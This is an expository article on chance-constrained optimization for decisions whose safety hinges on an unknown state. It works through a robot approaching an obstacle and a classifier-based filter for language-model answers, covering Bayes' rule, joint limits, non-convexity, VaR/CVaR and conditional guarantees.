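# Chance constraints for AI decisions whose safety depends on an unknown state

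## What is the difficulty when a safety requirement depends on an unknown state?

A chance constraint is a limit on the probability that a decision breaks a requirement. Planners and engineers use one when they have to act before they know the facts that determine whether the action is acceptable. A power company commits its generators before it knows the evening's demand. A robot starts moving with only an estimate of where an obstacle is. A program that screens a language model's answers must release or withhold each answer even when it is uncertain whether the answer is harmful. Nobody can promise a safe outcome in these cases, but a designer with some knowledge of how likely the possible facts are can promise that an unsafe outcome will be rare, and can state how rare.

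### Decision, state and estimate

Write u for the decision and s for the unknown state, meaning the facts that settle whether the decision is safe. The safety requirement then takes the form

c(u; s) ≥ 0,

where c is a function that comes out at zero or above if u is safe in state s, and below zero if it is not. The notation follows Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, who define the state by just this property: anyone who knew it could say with certainty whether the action is safe.

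The first example is the screening program, called the answer filter here. It either releases or withholds a candidate answer from a language model. The state has two values, harmful and harmless. Only the sign of c matters in this example. Releasing a harmful answer gives c = −1, and every other combination of decision and state gives c = +1, so withholding always counts as safe.

Suppose a robot is to drive u metres down a corridor, and an obstacle stands s metres ahead. Let c(u; s) = s − u be the clearance left when the robot stops. A negative clearance means a collision, but the size of c matters as well as its sign.

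Instead of the state s, the system has an estimate o, such as the label a classifier attaches to the answer or the reading of a distance sensor. The estimate carries information about the state but can be wrong. Kim and colleagues give the laser range sensors of self-driving cars as an example.

Some requirements do not depend on s. Suppose the robot must also keep below 2 metres per second. The robot chooses its own speed, so it can check this requirement with certainty before it moves. A cap on the length of an answer works the same way. Kim and colleagues note that such requirements do not need to be treated probabilistically. But the harmfulness of an answer is unknown when the filter must decide, just as the position of the obstacle is unknown when the robot must move. Although the filter has the whole text, it does not have the correct verdict on that text.

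### Simple responses and their faults

The simplest response is to treat the best guess as true. The NEOS Guide, an online introduction to optimization, describes a gas company that plans its purchases and storage around forecast prices and demand. The plan is valid only if the forecast is correct. For the robot, this approach means reading 10 metres off the sensor and driving 10 metres. If the obstacle is as likely to be nearer than the reading as farther away, the robot hits it half the time. The robot could leave a margin and drive only 9 metres, but whether one metre is enough depends on how large the sensor's errors get and how often, and the best guess doesn't include that information. The filter does even worse. If 2% of candidate answers are harmful, the best guess about any answer taken at random is that it is harmless, so a filter that acts on this guess is right 98% of the time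 but releases every harmful answer.

At the other extreme, a designer can require that c(u; s) ≥ 0 in every state that might occur. This requires only a list of possible states, not their probabilities, and it works well when some useful action meets the requirement. Often no useful action does. Because any candidate answer might be harmful, the filter withholds everything. If the distance sensor can fail outright, the robot stays where it is. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) notes that safety for all values of the uncertain data may be too costly or impossible, and *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) similarly criticizes overly conservative solutions. The designer could remove far-fetched states from the list, but deciding which states are far-fetched involves an unstated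 judgement about probability.

A more moderate approach is to give each outcome a harm score and limit the average. Designers have used it widely for language models. Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), learns one score for helpfulness and another for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the method as maximizing expected helpfulness while keeping the expected harm score under a limit. Averages are convenient to train on. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later method in the same family, also enforces safety only in expectation, on the ground that a worst-case condition over all possible answers makes optimization brittle. Averages also have the advantage of taking severity into account.

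When a safety requirement limits only an average, safe cases can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper, a positive cost means unsafe, the reverse of the sign convention for c. In one example, a model answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. The same effect appeared in training. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer, because the constraint was already met. Training that penalized each unsafe answer, with no credit for safe ones, reduced the number of unsafe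 answers. They aim for safety on every pair of prompt and answer, which is again the worst-case requirement, and they concede that a model that fully meets it may be impossible to find.

A safety requirement can use an average without letting one answer offset another if it scores every harmful answer 1 and every harmless answer 0. The average score is then the proportion of harmful answers, and a limit on that proportion is a chance constraint.

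### The chance constraint

In words: the probability that the decision breaks the requirement must not exceed a stated threshold. In symbols:

Pr( c(u; s) < 0 ) ≤ r.

The event inside the brackets is a violation, its probability is the violation probability, and r is the threshold (also written α, δ or ε). The formula holds the decision u fixed and takes the probability over the possible states. If 2% of candidate answers are harmful and the filter has no classifier, releasing an answer has a violation probability of 2%, which is allowed at r = 5% but not at r = 1%. The robot can choose how far to drive. Each extra metre raises the probability of a collision, and the robot may continue until that probability reaches r. For the speed cap, the violation probability is either 0 or 1, so the formula adds nothing to an ordinary check.

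Nemirovski and Shapiro describe the chance constraint as a compromise with the demand for safety in all states. At r = 0, the constraint requires safety in all states except those of probability zero. A larger r can allow more decisions, but the constraint still requires a probability distribution over the states, which Nemirovski and Shapiro warn is not always easy to know. The constraint also ignores severity, so a collision with a centimetre of overlap counts the same as one with a metre.

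Chance constraints came out of a project for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972). The company needed a plan for making, storing and distributing heating oil, and demand depended on the weather. The first model treated nature as an opponent in a game, so the plan had to hold up against the worst that nature was allowed to do. The modellers were dissatisfied, partly because "clairvoyant malevolence" seemed a poor description of the weather. They also had a more practical reason. The company's policy was to supply all demand, but the weather could produce more demand than its resources could meet, and the modellers found that this had already happened several times. They therefore looked for a way to state a policy that would hold almost all the time.

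Charnes, Cooper and Symonds published the heating-oil work in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). Charnes and Cooper named the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), which is usually cited for it. In *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables* (1966), Hillier describes the early form, in which each requirement has its own limit, and calls that limit the "allowable risk".

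When a decision must satisfy several requirements at once, separate limits on each don't determine how often at least one is violated. Suppose there are twenty requirements, each with a violation probability of 1%. At least one is violated in 1% of cases if the violations always occur together, and in 20% if they never coincide. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, therefore placed the limit on the joint probability that all the requirements hold. Hillier thought this form might be more suitable when the requirements depend strongly on one another, though harder to work with.

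The method was still used mainly in operations research, the study of planning problems like the oil company's, but control engineers adopted it too. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe an electricity utility that minimizes its expected costs while keeping the probability of a shortfall at peak demand below an acceptable level. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (2019) lists other uses, including chemical processing, water management and machine learning. More recently, Kim and colleagues have built chance constraints into a general framework for AI systems, and *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies them to false statements by language models.

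### What a classifier's label says about the state

So far the filter has used only the fact that 2% of candidate answers are harmful. Now we add a classifier that flags 95% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. The probability that a flagged answer is harmful is then about 28%, far below the 95% that many people first guess.

Counting is the easiest way to see why. Of 10,000 candidate answers, 200 are harmful and 9,800 harmless.

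| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 680 of the 10,000 answers (6.8%), and 190 of those (27.9%) are harmful. Of the 9,320 unflagged answers, 10 (0.107%) are harmful. Most flags are false alarms because harmless answers are so much more common. The classifier flags only 5% of the 9,800 harmless answers, but that is 490 answers, more than the 190 it correctly flags by catching 95% of the 200 harmful ones.

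Each of these percentages is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Pr(harmful | flagged) is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. It is a different quantity from Pr(flagged | harmful), the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags, and the mistaken reply of 95% comes from confusing the two. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

Pr(harmful | flagged) = Pr(flagged | harmful) × Pr(harmful) / Pr(flagged)

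= (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98)

= 0.019 / 0.068 ≈ 0.279.

The denominator is the total probability of a flag, whether the answer is harmful or harmless. The 2% is the prior probability of harm, before the filter receives the label. The posterior probability is 27.9% for a flagged answer and 0.107% for an unflagged one. The classifier sorts the candidates into a small group where harm is common and a large group where it is rare, without changing how many answers are harmful.

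Even in the small group, most answers are harmless. A filter that computed the posterior correctly but then treated the most probable state as true would release every flagged answer, although more than one in four is harmful. The posterior is useful only if the filter compares the probability of harm with a threshold.

The result depends heavily on the prior. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports error rates for a real filter, a small open model that checks an answer while a language model is still generating it. On XSTest-Response, a test set built around questions that sound dangerous but are benign, the filter flags 5.4% of the harmless answers and misses 6.4% of the harmful ones, rates similar to those of the invented classifier. Because 17.5% of the answers in that test set are harmful, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 79% that a flagged answer is harmful.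 With the same error rates, that probability would be only about 26% on a service where 2% of answers are harmful.

Error rates also vary with the material. On WildGuardTest, another of the test sets, Lenin and colleagues found a similar false alarm rate, 4.9%, but the filter missed 30.1% of the harmful answers. With those rates and a prior of 2%, an unflagged answer has a 0.64% probability of being harmful, about six times the 0.107% for the invented filter.

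## How is the requirement written as a bound on violation probability?

A limit on the violation probability rules decisions out, but it does not choose among those that remain. A filter that withholds every answer meets any limit, and so does a robot that never moves. The full problem therefore includes a cost J(u), a number that the designer would like to keep small:

minimize J(u) over all u in U, subject to Pr( c(u; s) < 0 ) ≤ r.

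U is the set of decisions that pass every check, such as the speed cap, that doesn't involve the unknown state. The robot's cost can be J(u) = −u, because a longer drive is better. The filter's cost can be 1 for withholding an answer and 0 for releasing it. Before any estimate arrives, the probability is the prior probability. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) considers chance constraints as a remedy for undesirable behaviour in machine learning and finds them workable when the user knows the distribution. Küçükyavuz and Jiang say r is typically 5% or less for cautious decision makers.

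The decision u can be a language model's full set of weights. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses the same form for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, which can weaken its refusals. J is the model's error on the new task. The state is a safety example, a prompt with its desired safe answer, picked at random from a fixed collection. A violation occurs if fine-tuning makes the model less likely to give that answer by more than a set amount. With r = 5%, violations may occur on at most one safety example in twenty.

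### Separate limits and a joint limit

Most systems have several requirements, c₁ to cₘ. The designer can limit the probability of violating each one separately, so that Pr( cᵢ(u; s) < 0 ) ≤ rᵢ for every i. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Each kind of safety cost has its own limit on the total over a run and its own maximum probability of exceeding that limit. Miller and Wagner's joint constraint instead limits the probability that at least one requirement fails.

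Suppose the robot must avoid the obstacle, keep a doorway clear and get back to its charger before the battery runs out, and the designer limits each violation probability to 1%. In 10,000 runs, each requirement then fails about 100 times at most. Adding the three numbers counts every bad run at least once, and counts a run with two failures twice. So no more than about 300 runs go wrong in any way. This is the union bound:

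Pr(A₁ or A₂ or A₃) ≤ Pr(A₁) + Pr(A₂) + Pr(A₃).

The joint violation probability is at its maximum of 3% if no run has more than one failure, and about 2.97% (1 − 0.99³) if the failures are independent.

Designers also use the bound in the other direction. To keep the joint probability under 3%, they divide the 3% among the requirements, usually in equal shares, and enforce each share separately. This always keeps the joint probability within the limit, but it can be stricter than necessary. If a slippery floor causes all three failures together, equal shares hold the joint probability to 1%, and the robot could have driven farther. Kogan and Lejeune call the method very conservative in *Threshold Boolean Form for Joint Probabilistic Constraints with Random Technology Matrix*. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022) report in *Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constraints* that it can do badly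 even with the best possible shares. The excess strictness comes from overlap between failures, so there is almost none when failures are independent and r is small, as the figure of 2.97% shows.

An exact method is to define c(u; s) as the smallest of c₁(u; s) to cₘ(u; s). Then c is negative whenever any requirement fails, so one ordinary chance constraint covers them all. Nemirovski and Shapiro warn that c may lose the simple form that made the separate functions easy to handle.

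Separate limits make sense when some violations are worse than others, for instance 0.1% for collisions and 5% for a blocked doorway. A joint limit, which doesn't distinguish between violations, suits cases where any single failure spoils the run.

### Finitely many states

The problem is easiest to solve by hand when the state has only a few possible values. Suppose the obstacle stands at one of four distances:

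| Distance to obstacle | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12 m | 0.90 |
| 8 m | 0.07 |
| 5 m | 0.025 |
| 2 m | 0.005 |

A decision meets the chance constraint exactly when the states in which it is unsafe have a total probability of at most r. The designer may ignore any set of states whose probabilities sum to at most r, but must then find a decision that is safe in all the others. At r = 0.03, the designer may ignore the last two states, because 0.025 + 0.005 = 0.03. The state at 8 m is too probable to ignore, so the robot may drive at most 8 m.

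At r = 0.029 the answer drops to 5 m. The designer can no longer ignore both near positions, and ignoring only the one at 5 m doesn't help because the robot would still have to stop at 2 m. When there are finitely many states, a tiny change in the threshold can either leave the decision unchanged or change it a lot.

To hand the problem to a solver, the designer adds a variable zᵢ for each state, equal to 1 if the decision may be unsafe in that state and 0 if it must be safe. With pᵢ for the probabilities and M for a large constant, the constraints are

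c(u; sᵢ) ≥ −M zᵢ for every state i,

p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + p₃z₃ + p₄z₄ ≤ r,

each zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

If zᵢ = 0, the first line is the ordinary safety requirement. If zᵢ = 1, it becomes c(u; sᵢ) ≥ −M, which holds for every decision once M is large enough. The robot never has reason to drive more than 12 m, so it can overrun an obstacle by at most 10 m, and M = 10 is enough. The second line limits the total probability of the ignored states, those with zᵢ = 1, to at most r.

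An M that is far too large slows the solver down. Solvers usually start by letting each zᵢ take fractional values. With M = 1,000, a zᵢ of 0.01 allows an overrun of 10 m but uses only a hundredth of the state's probability, so the relaxed problem permits nearly everything and does little to narrow the solver's search. The threshold can be used to find a better M. Because the robot can never ignore the obstacle at 8 m, it never drives more than 8 m, and M can shrink to 3 for the state at 5 m and to 6 for the state at 2 m. Such tightening matters in practice. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a test on 36 planning problems, each with 2,000 or 2,500 states, in which a company chooses servers before it knows its clients' demands. The plain formulation solved none of them within an hour. A method that used stronger constraints and also split the problem up by state solved all but two, with average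 times between about 3 and 35 minutes.

In a single corridor, the states to ignore are the nearest obstacle positions, taken in order until ignoring another would exceed the allowed violation probability. With several requirements under a joint limit, no such order exists, and the number of possible sets of states to ignore roughly doubles with each added state. Küçükyavuz and Jiang note that the problem is then NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

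### A normally distributed state

Now let the obstacle stand at any distance s, with a normal distribution of mean 10 m and standard deviation 2 m. The drive is safe if u ≤ s. Write Φ for the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The violation probability is

Pr(s < u) = Φ( (u − 10) / 2 ).

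This has to be at most r. Since Φ increases with its argument, the condition is the same as (u − 10)/2 ≤ Φ⁻¹(r), or

u ≤ 10 + 2 Φ⁻¹(r).

For r = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so u ≤ 10 − 2.326 × 2 = 5.35 m. The constraint no longer contains a probability. It is an ordinary limit on the distance, equal to the expected position minus a safety margin of 4.65 m. The constraint sets this margin, which a robot relying on its best guess has no way to choose.

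| Threshold r | Longest allowed drive |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10.00 m |
| 10% | 7.44 m |
| 5% | 6.71 m |
| 1% | 5.35 m |
| 0.1% | 3.82 m |

The last row is doubtful because it depends on the shape of the distribution far from the mean, where a designer has the least evidence. Stanford's *Chance constrained optimization*, a set of lecture slides, calls a requirement of 99.9% "meaningless" unless one is sure about the tails. Even the 5.35 m depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, and wants the limit to hold for every distribution with those values, a formula in Küçükyavuz and Jiang's survey replaces 2.326 with √((1 − r)/r), which is 9.95 at r = 1%. The margin then becomes 19.9 m, and the robot cannot move at all.

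The same derivation works when the decision multiplies the unknown quantities. Let u list the metres that the robot drives on carpet, tile and gravel, let the vector a hold the uncertain energy use per metre on each, and let b be the battery's capacity. The requirement is aᵀu ≤ b, where aᵀu is the total energy used. If a is normal with mean ā and covariance matrix Σ, the total is normal too, with mean āᵀu and standard deviation √(uᵀΣu), and the chance constraint becomes

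āᵀu + Φ⁻¹(1 − r) √(uᵀΣu) ≤ b.

Kogan and Lejeune credit this form to Kataoka and to van de Panne and Popp. The margin now depends on the decision, so the robot can shrink it by choosing floors whose energy use is more predictable.

The Stanford slides give a financial example of such a constraint. An investor divides money among ten assets whose returns are normally distributed. The plan with the highest expected return, 10.66%, has a 20.3% probability of losing money. Limiting that probability to 5% lowers the highest expected return to 7.51%. An equal split among the assets has an expected return of only 3.41% and an 18.9% probability of losing money.

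### Why the set of allowed decisions can be non-convex

A set of decisions is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside the set. Convexity helps solvers because they mostly improve a decision in small steps. If both the set and the cost are convex, a decision that no small change can improve is the best one overall. *On the Convexity of Level-sets of Probability Functions* (Laguel, Van Ackooij and colleagues, 2021) studies convexity for this reason. On a non-convex set, a solver can get stuck at a poor decision.

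A chance constraint can make the set of allowed decisions non-convex. Suppose a controller sends one robot u₁ metres down one corridor and another robot u₂ metres down a second corridor. Each corridor has a 2% probability of being blocked at 2 m, and the two blockages never occur together. A corridor that isn't blocked is clear for 10 m. Let the limit on the probability of any collision be 3%. The decisions (u₁, u₂) = (10, 2) and (2, 10) each have a violation probability of 2%, so the constraint allows both. At their midpoint, (6, 6), either blockage causes a collision, so the violation probability is 4% and the constraint forbids the decision.

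In this example the controller can ignore either blockage but not both. Each choice gives a box-shaped set of safe decisions, and the allowed set is the L-shaped union of the two boxes. In general, every permissible choice of ignored states adds another piece to the allowed set, and a union of convex pieces often isn't convex. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that this can happen even when c is linear in both the decision and the state.

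András Prékopa, a Hungarian mathematician, found a wide class of problems in which it does not happen. His condition is on the logarithm of the probability density. A function f is log-concave if

f( λx + (1 − λ)y ) ≥ f(x)^λ f(y)^(1−λ)

for all x and y and every λ between 0 and 1, which for a positive f means that log f is concave. The normal density qualifies, because its logarithm is a downward-opening parabola. A density with two separate humps does not. Prékopa (1971), in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming*, proved the central theorem and applied it to the normal distribution and several others. He called the result "unexpectedly good behaviour", since in the most common practical cases the probability of meeting the requirements is not itself a concave function of the decision.

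The set of allowed decisions u is convex, whatever the threshold, if the safe pairs (u, s) form a convex set and the density of s is log-concave. Prékopa proved in *On logarithmic concave measures and functions* (1973) that integrating a log-concave function of several variables over some of them leaves a log-concave function of the rest. Because the safe pairs form a convex set, the function that equals 1 on them and 0 elsewhere is log-concave, and so is its product with the density. Integrating this product over s gives the probability that u is safe, which is therefore log-concave in u. If decisions u₁ and u₂ are each safe with a probability of at least 1 − r, then for any λ between 0 and 1, the decision λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂ is safe with a probability of at least (1 − r)^λ (1 − r)^(1−λ), which equals 1 − r.

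In the two-corridor example, the L shape therefore disappears if the two obstacle distances have a joint normal distribution, even a strongly correlated one. The L shape came from the separate lumps of probability. *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015) shows that the same reasoning applies to a quantity that must stay between two limits.

Laguel and colleagues call cases that satisfy the condition on safe pairs "exceptional", and the battery problem does not satisfy it because the decision multiplies the unknown energy use. In the version of the battery problem with a normal distribution, the allowed set is still convex if r is at most 50%, because Φ⁻¹(1 − r) is then not negative and the margin adds to the mean. Laguel and colleagues show that for many other distributions, the set also becomes convex once the required probability of safety exceeds a level that they can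 compute. A stricter safety requirement can therefore make the allowed set convex, but it leaves fewer decisions to choose from. *Convexity of chance constraints for elliptical and skewed distributions with copula structures* (2025) covers cases where the dependence between the random quantities itself changes with the decision.

Log-concavity doesn't help when a robot has to drive around an obstacle in an open room. The robot can pass on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes runs into the obstacle, even if the robot knows exactly where the obstacle is. Even when the allowed set is convex, the solver must also be able to compute the violation probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro call this combination a "rare commodity". In one of their examples, the uncertain coefficients are uniform on a box and the allowed set is convex for any r below 50%, but computing the probability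 accurately is intractable when there are many coefficients.

### A limit on a quantile

A chance constraint can also be written as a limit on a quantile, a point that separates the worst outcomes from the rest. Let L = −c(u; s), so that L is positive when the decision is unsafe. For the robot, L = u − s is the overrun. The value at risk (VaR) of L at level 1 − r is this quantile, the smallest number t such that L ≤ t with probability at least 1 − r. The condition Pr(L > 0) ≤ r holds exactly when VaR ≤ 0. When the robot drives 5.35 m at r = 1%, the VaR of its overrun is zero.

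The constraint ignores severity because a quantile does not depend on how far the outcomes beyond it lie. In the example with four distances, if the obstacle at 5 m stood at 1 m instead, the overrun after an 8 m drive would grow from 3 m to 7 m, but the constraint at r = 3% would still allow that drive.

### Expected harm and the average of the worst cases

Two other limits account for severity. One bounds the expected harm, the average of H = max(L, 0). H counts each overrun at its full size and each safe run as zero, so safe runs cannot offset unsafe ones. Küçükyavuz and Jiang call limits on average shortfalls of this kind integrated chance constraints. At 5.35 m, the robot's overrun averages about 0.7 cm over all runs, but 68 cm in runs that end in a collision.

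Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of L over the worst share r of outcomes. The general definition, which also covers states with lumps of probability, is

CVaR = the minimum over t of [ t + E( max(L − t, 0) ) / r ].

CVaR is the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, and VaR is the mildest of them, so CVaR is never less than VaR. Any decision with CVaR ≤ 0 therefore also meets the chance constraint. For the obstacle whose distance is normally distributed, the average distance in the nearest 1% of cases is 4.67 m, so CVaR ≤ 0 limits the drive to 4.67 m. The collision probability is then about 0.39%, compared with the 1% allowed.

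Solvers can often handle this stricter condition when they cannot handle the chance constraint. If L is convex in the decision, CVaR is convex too, and with finitely many states and linear requirements the problem needs no zᵢ variables. However, the resulting decision can be more cautious than the designer wanted. In an example from the Stanford slides, ten random requirements must all hold together with a probability of 90%. A plan based on average values earned a revenue of 7.98 but met all ten requirements only 3% of the time on fresh samples. The CVaR plan met them 96% of the time but earned only 3.60, so a less cautious plan may have earned more and still met the 90% requirement.

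The three measures can give completely different results when each is used as a limit on its own. Suppose the robot can take one of three routes, and any contact is a violation.

| Route past | Probability of contact | Damage on contact | Expected damage | Average damage in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glass cabinet | 1% | $8,000 | $80 | $1,600 |
| Stacked boxes | 10% | $600 | $60 | $600 |
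| Potted plants | 50% | $200 | $100 | $200 |

For the cabinet, a fifth of the worst 5% of runs cause $8,000 of damage and the rest cause none, so the CVaR is $1,600. A chance constraint with r = 5% allows only the route past the cabinet. A limit of $70 on expected damage allows only the route past the boxes, and a limit of $500 on CVaR allows only the route past the plants. Each measure ranks a different route as the safest, so adjusting the limits would not resolve the disagreement.

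An owner who makes 10,000 such trips and pays for the repairs has good reason to use expected damage. The boxes will cost about $600,000 in total, the cabinet $800,000 and the plants $1,000,000. An owner who would be ruined by a single $8,000 bill should use CVaR and choose the plants. Violation probability is the right measure if any contact ruins the delivery, because the price of the furniture then hardly matters.

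The violation probability is also the only one of the three measures that needs no scale of harm. This is a considerable advantage for the answer filter, since few people would agree on how many insults are as bad as one set of instructions for making a poison. If a harmful answer scores 1 and a harmless one 0, as before, expected harm equals the violation probability p. CVaR is p/r when p is at most r, so all three measures rank decisions in the same order under that condition. *CORA* (2026), a method for AI agents that operate phone apps, scores actions this way and bounds the expected rate of harmful actions that the agent carries out.

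Where severity varies, Entesari and Fazlyab argue against relying on an average, proving that a low average permits frequent large failures. If the average harm may be at most 0.1 and any harm above 1 is unacceptable, a system can do harm of 1.1 in 9% of cases and none in the rest, for an average of 0.099. However, Markov's inequality limits how frequent such failures can be. If harm is never negative and its average is 0.1, it can exceed 1 in at most 10% of cases. A designer who wants no more than 1% of such cases can lower the limit on the average to 0.01, though this also forbids many acceptable systems whose harms are frequent but small.

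Entesari and Fazlyab's own method comes close to bounding expected harm instead of counting violations. A count of violations jumps as the model's weights change, but gradient-based training needs a smooth slope. They therefore replace the count for each safety example with a ramp, max(1 + β(d − τ), 0), where d is the drop in the log probability of the safe answer and τ is the largest acceptable drop. The ramp is never lower than the count, so keeping its average under the allowed violation rate r is enough to satisfy the chance constraint. In the main experiments β is 10 and τ is 0.1, so the ramp reduces to max(10d, 0). At r = 5%, the average of max(d, 0) must then be at most 0.005. By Markov's inequality, this bound on expected harm guarantees that at most 5% of examples violate the limit. They report that the method did better than seven earlier defences on three models when half of the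 training data was harmful. That result supports giving no credit for examples that improve, but it is weaker evidence that counting violations works better than averaging harm.

CVaR is the most natural choice where rare disasters matter most, but it is also the hardest to estimate. The worst 1% of 10,000 test runs is only 100 runs, so a single catastrophe among them can greatly change their average loss. If no catastrophe occurs during the test, the estimate does not reflect the possibility of one.

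## What changes when the decision is made after seeing an estimate?

Without a sensor, the robot uses the same limit on every run, 5.35 m at r = 1%. Once it has a reading o, it can drive farther after a long reading and stop earlier after a short one. The designer then chooses a rule u(o), which gives a decision for every estimate the system might receive. The filter's rule needs only two entries, one for flagged answers and one for unflagged ones. The robot's rule is a formula that turns readings into distances.

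Chance-constrained programming included rules of this kind early on. Charnes and colleagues define it as the choice of a decision rule, and they sort rules by how much information they use. A "zero-order" rule gives the same decision whatever the system observes, like the fixed drive of 5.35 m. A "clairvoyant" rule depends even on facts that nobody has observed yet, so nobody can carry it out, but its performance bounds what any usable rule can achieve.

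### Three meanings of one limit

Before the system acts, both the state and the estimate are uncertain, so "violation probability at most r" no longer has a single meaning. The overall constraint takes the probability over both together:

Pr( c(u(o); s) < 0 ) ≤ r.

At r = 1%, no more than one run in a hundred may end in a collision, counted across all readings. The per-estimate constraint must hold separately for each estimate:

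Pr( c(u(o); s) < 0 | o ) ≤ r for every o.

This probability comes from the posterior. Whatever the sensor reading, the drive that follows has at most a 1% chance of a collision. Kim and colleagues use this form with a user-supplied prior. Any exact reading from a continuous sensor has probability zero, so *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs* (Yang, Jiang and Lyu, 2026) conditions on a range of nearby readings instead.

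The per-state guarantee holds the state fixed and lets the estimate vary:

Pr( c(u(o); s) < 0 | s ) ≤ r for every s.

Wherever the obstacle is, errors in the reading cause a collision at most 1% of the time. The formula doesn't include a prior because this limit holds no matter how likely each state is.

Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, used both the overall and the per-estimate constraint, which they called "total" and "conditional" chance constraints. Their planner decides period by period, after observing what happened in earlier periods. If a rule can choose a different speed after each reading, the speed is uncertain beforehand, so an overall constraint on the speed cap at r = 1% would let the robot deliberately break the cap after 1% of readings. Charnes and Kirby's total model contains a requirement of this type, that each period's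 decision be non-negative with at least a given probability. In their conditional model, the observations determine the decision, so they replace this requirement with an ordinary constraint that the decision always be non-negative.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) draws similar distinctions for conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The weakest guarantee holds only on average. Stronger ones hold for each input, which corresponds to the estimate, or for each true label, which corresponds to the state.

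### Why the overall constraint is weaker

Suppose a rule meets the per-estimate constraint. Sort the cases by estimate and add them up:

Pr(violation) = Σ Pr(o) × Pr(violation | o) ≤ Σ Pr(o) × r = r.

The sums run over all estimates. The inequality holds because each conditional probability is at most r, and the last step holds because the probabilities of the estimates sum to 1. So the rule also meets the overall constraint. For continuous readings, an integral replaces the sum. Replacing o with s in the same line proves that a per-state guarantee implies the overall constraint for any prior.

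The converse is false, because an average can equal r while some of its terms are far above r. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must be safe with at least 70% probability and will receive one of three equally likely observations. The probability of safety is 10% after one of them and 100% after each of the other two. The average is 70%, so the plan meets the overall constraint even though the chance of a violation is 90% after one of the observations.

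*Contextual chance-constrained and risk averse optimization* (Pagnoncelli, 2021) gives a milder case. An investor divides money between two assets and wants at least a 90% probability of keeping 80% of it. Returns vary more in a bear market than in a bull market. The best single plan for a mixture of the two markets puts 57% into the riskier asset. This plan keeps 80% of the money with a probability of about 92% in a bull market, but only 88.6% in a bear market. An investor who knows which market it is can put up to about 93% into the riskier asset in a bull market, but only about 28% in a bear market. *Contextual Chance-Constrained Programming* (2020) argues more generally that a plan that ignores such information may be unusable.

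*End-to-end Conditional Robust Optimization* (2024) detects this kind of offsetting with a single number. The paper considers sets of outcomes that a decision has to withstand, each with some probability of containing the actual outcome. For each observation, it squares the gap between that probability and the target, then averages the squares. In Zhitnikov and Indelman's example, the gaps of −0.6, +0.3 and +0.3 average zero, but their squares average 0.18. Unlike a chance constraint, this measure also penalizes an observation after which the plan is safer than it needs to be.

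### The answer filter at r = 1%

The posterior probability of harm is 0.107% for unflagged answers and 27.9% for flagged ones, so the per-estimate constraint lets the filter release only the unflagged ones.

The overall constraint leaves room for more. Harmful unflagged answers are 10 out of every 10,000 candidates, so releasing all unflagged answers uses only 0.001 of the permitted 0.01. Harmful flagged answers make up another 0.019 of all candidates. The filter may therefore release a share f of the flagged answers as long as

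0.001 + 0.019 f ≤ 0.01,

which gives f = 0.009/0.019, or about 47%. If the filter picks these answers at random, each one is still 27.9% likely to be harmful.

Random choice creates a loophole in the per-estimate constraint too. The designer of a filter that released 3.5% of flagged answers by lot could argue that, before the draw, a flagged answer has less than a 1% probability of being both harmful and released. Treating the draw as part of the estimate closes the loophole. Charnes and colleagues model randomized rules this way, as rules that respond to an extra random observation. The constraint then applies after the draw and forbids releasing any flagged answer.

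The per-state guarantee is much stricter in this example. Withholding always counts as safe, so only the harmful state matters, and the filter may release at most 1% of harmful answers. The classifier misses 5% of them. The filter must therefore also withhold four out of five unflagged answers, again at random, because they all have the same label.

| Requirement | Answers released per 10,000 | Harmful answers among them | Share of all harmful answers released |
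|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 9,642 | 100 | 50% |
| Per-estimate | 9,320 | 10 | 5% |
| Per-state | 1,864 | 2 | 1% |

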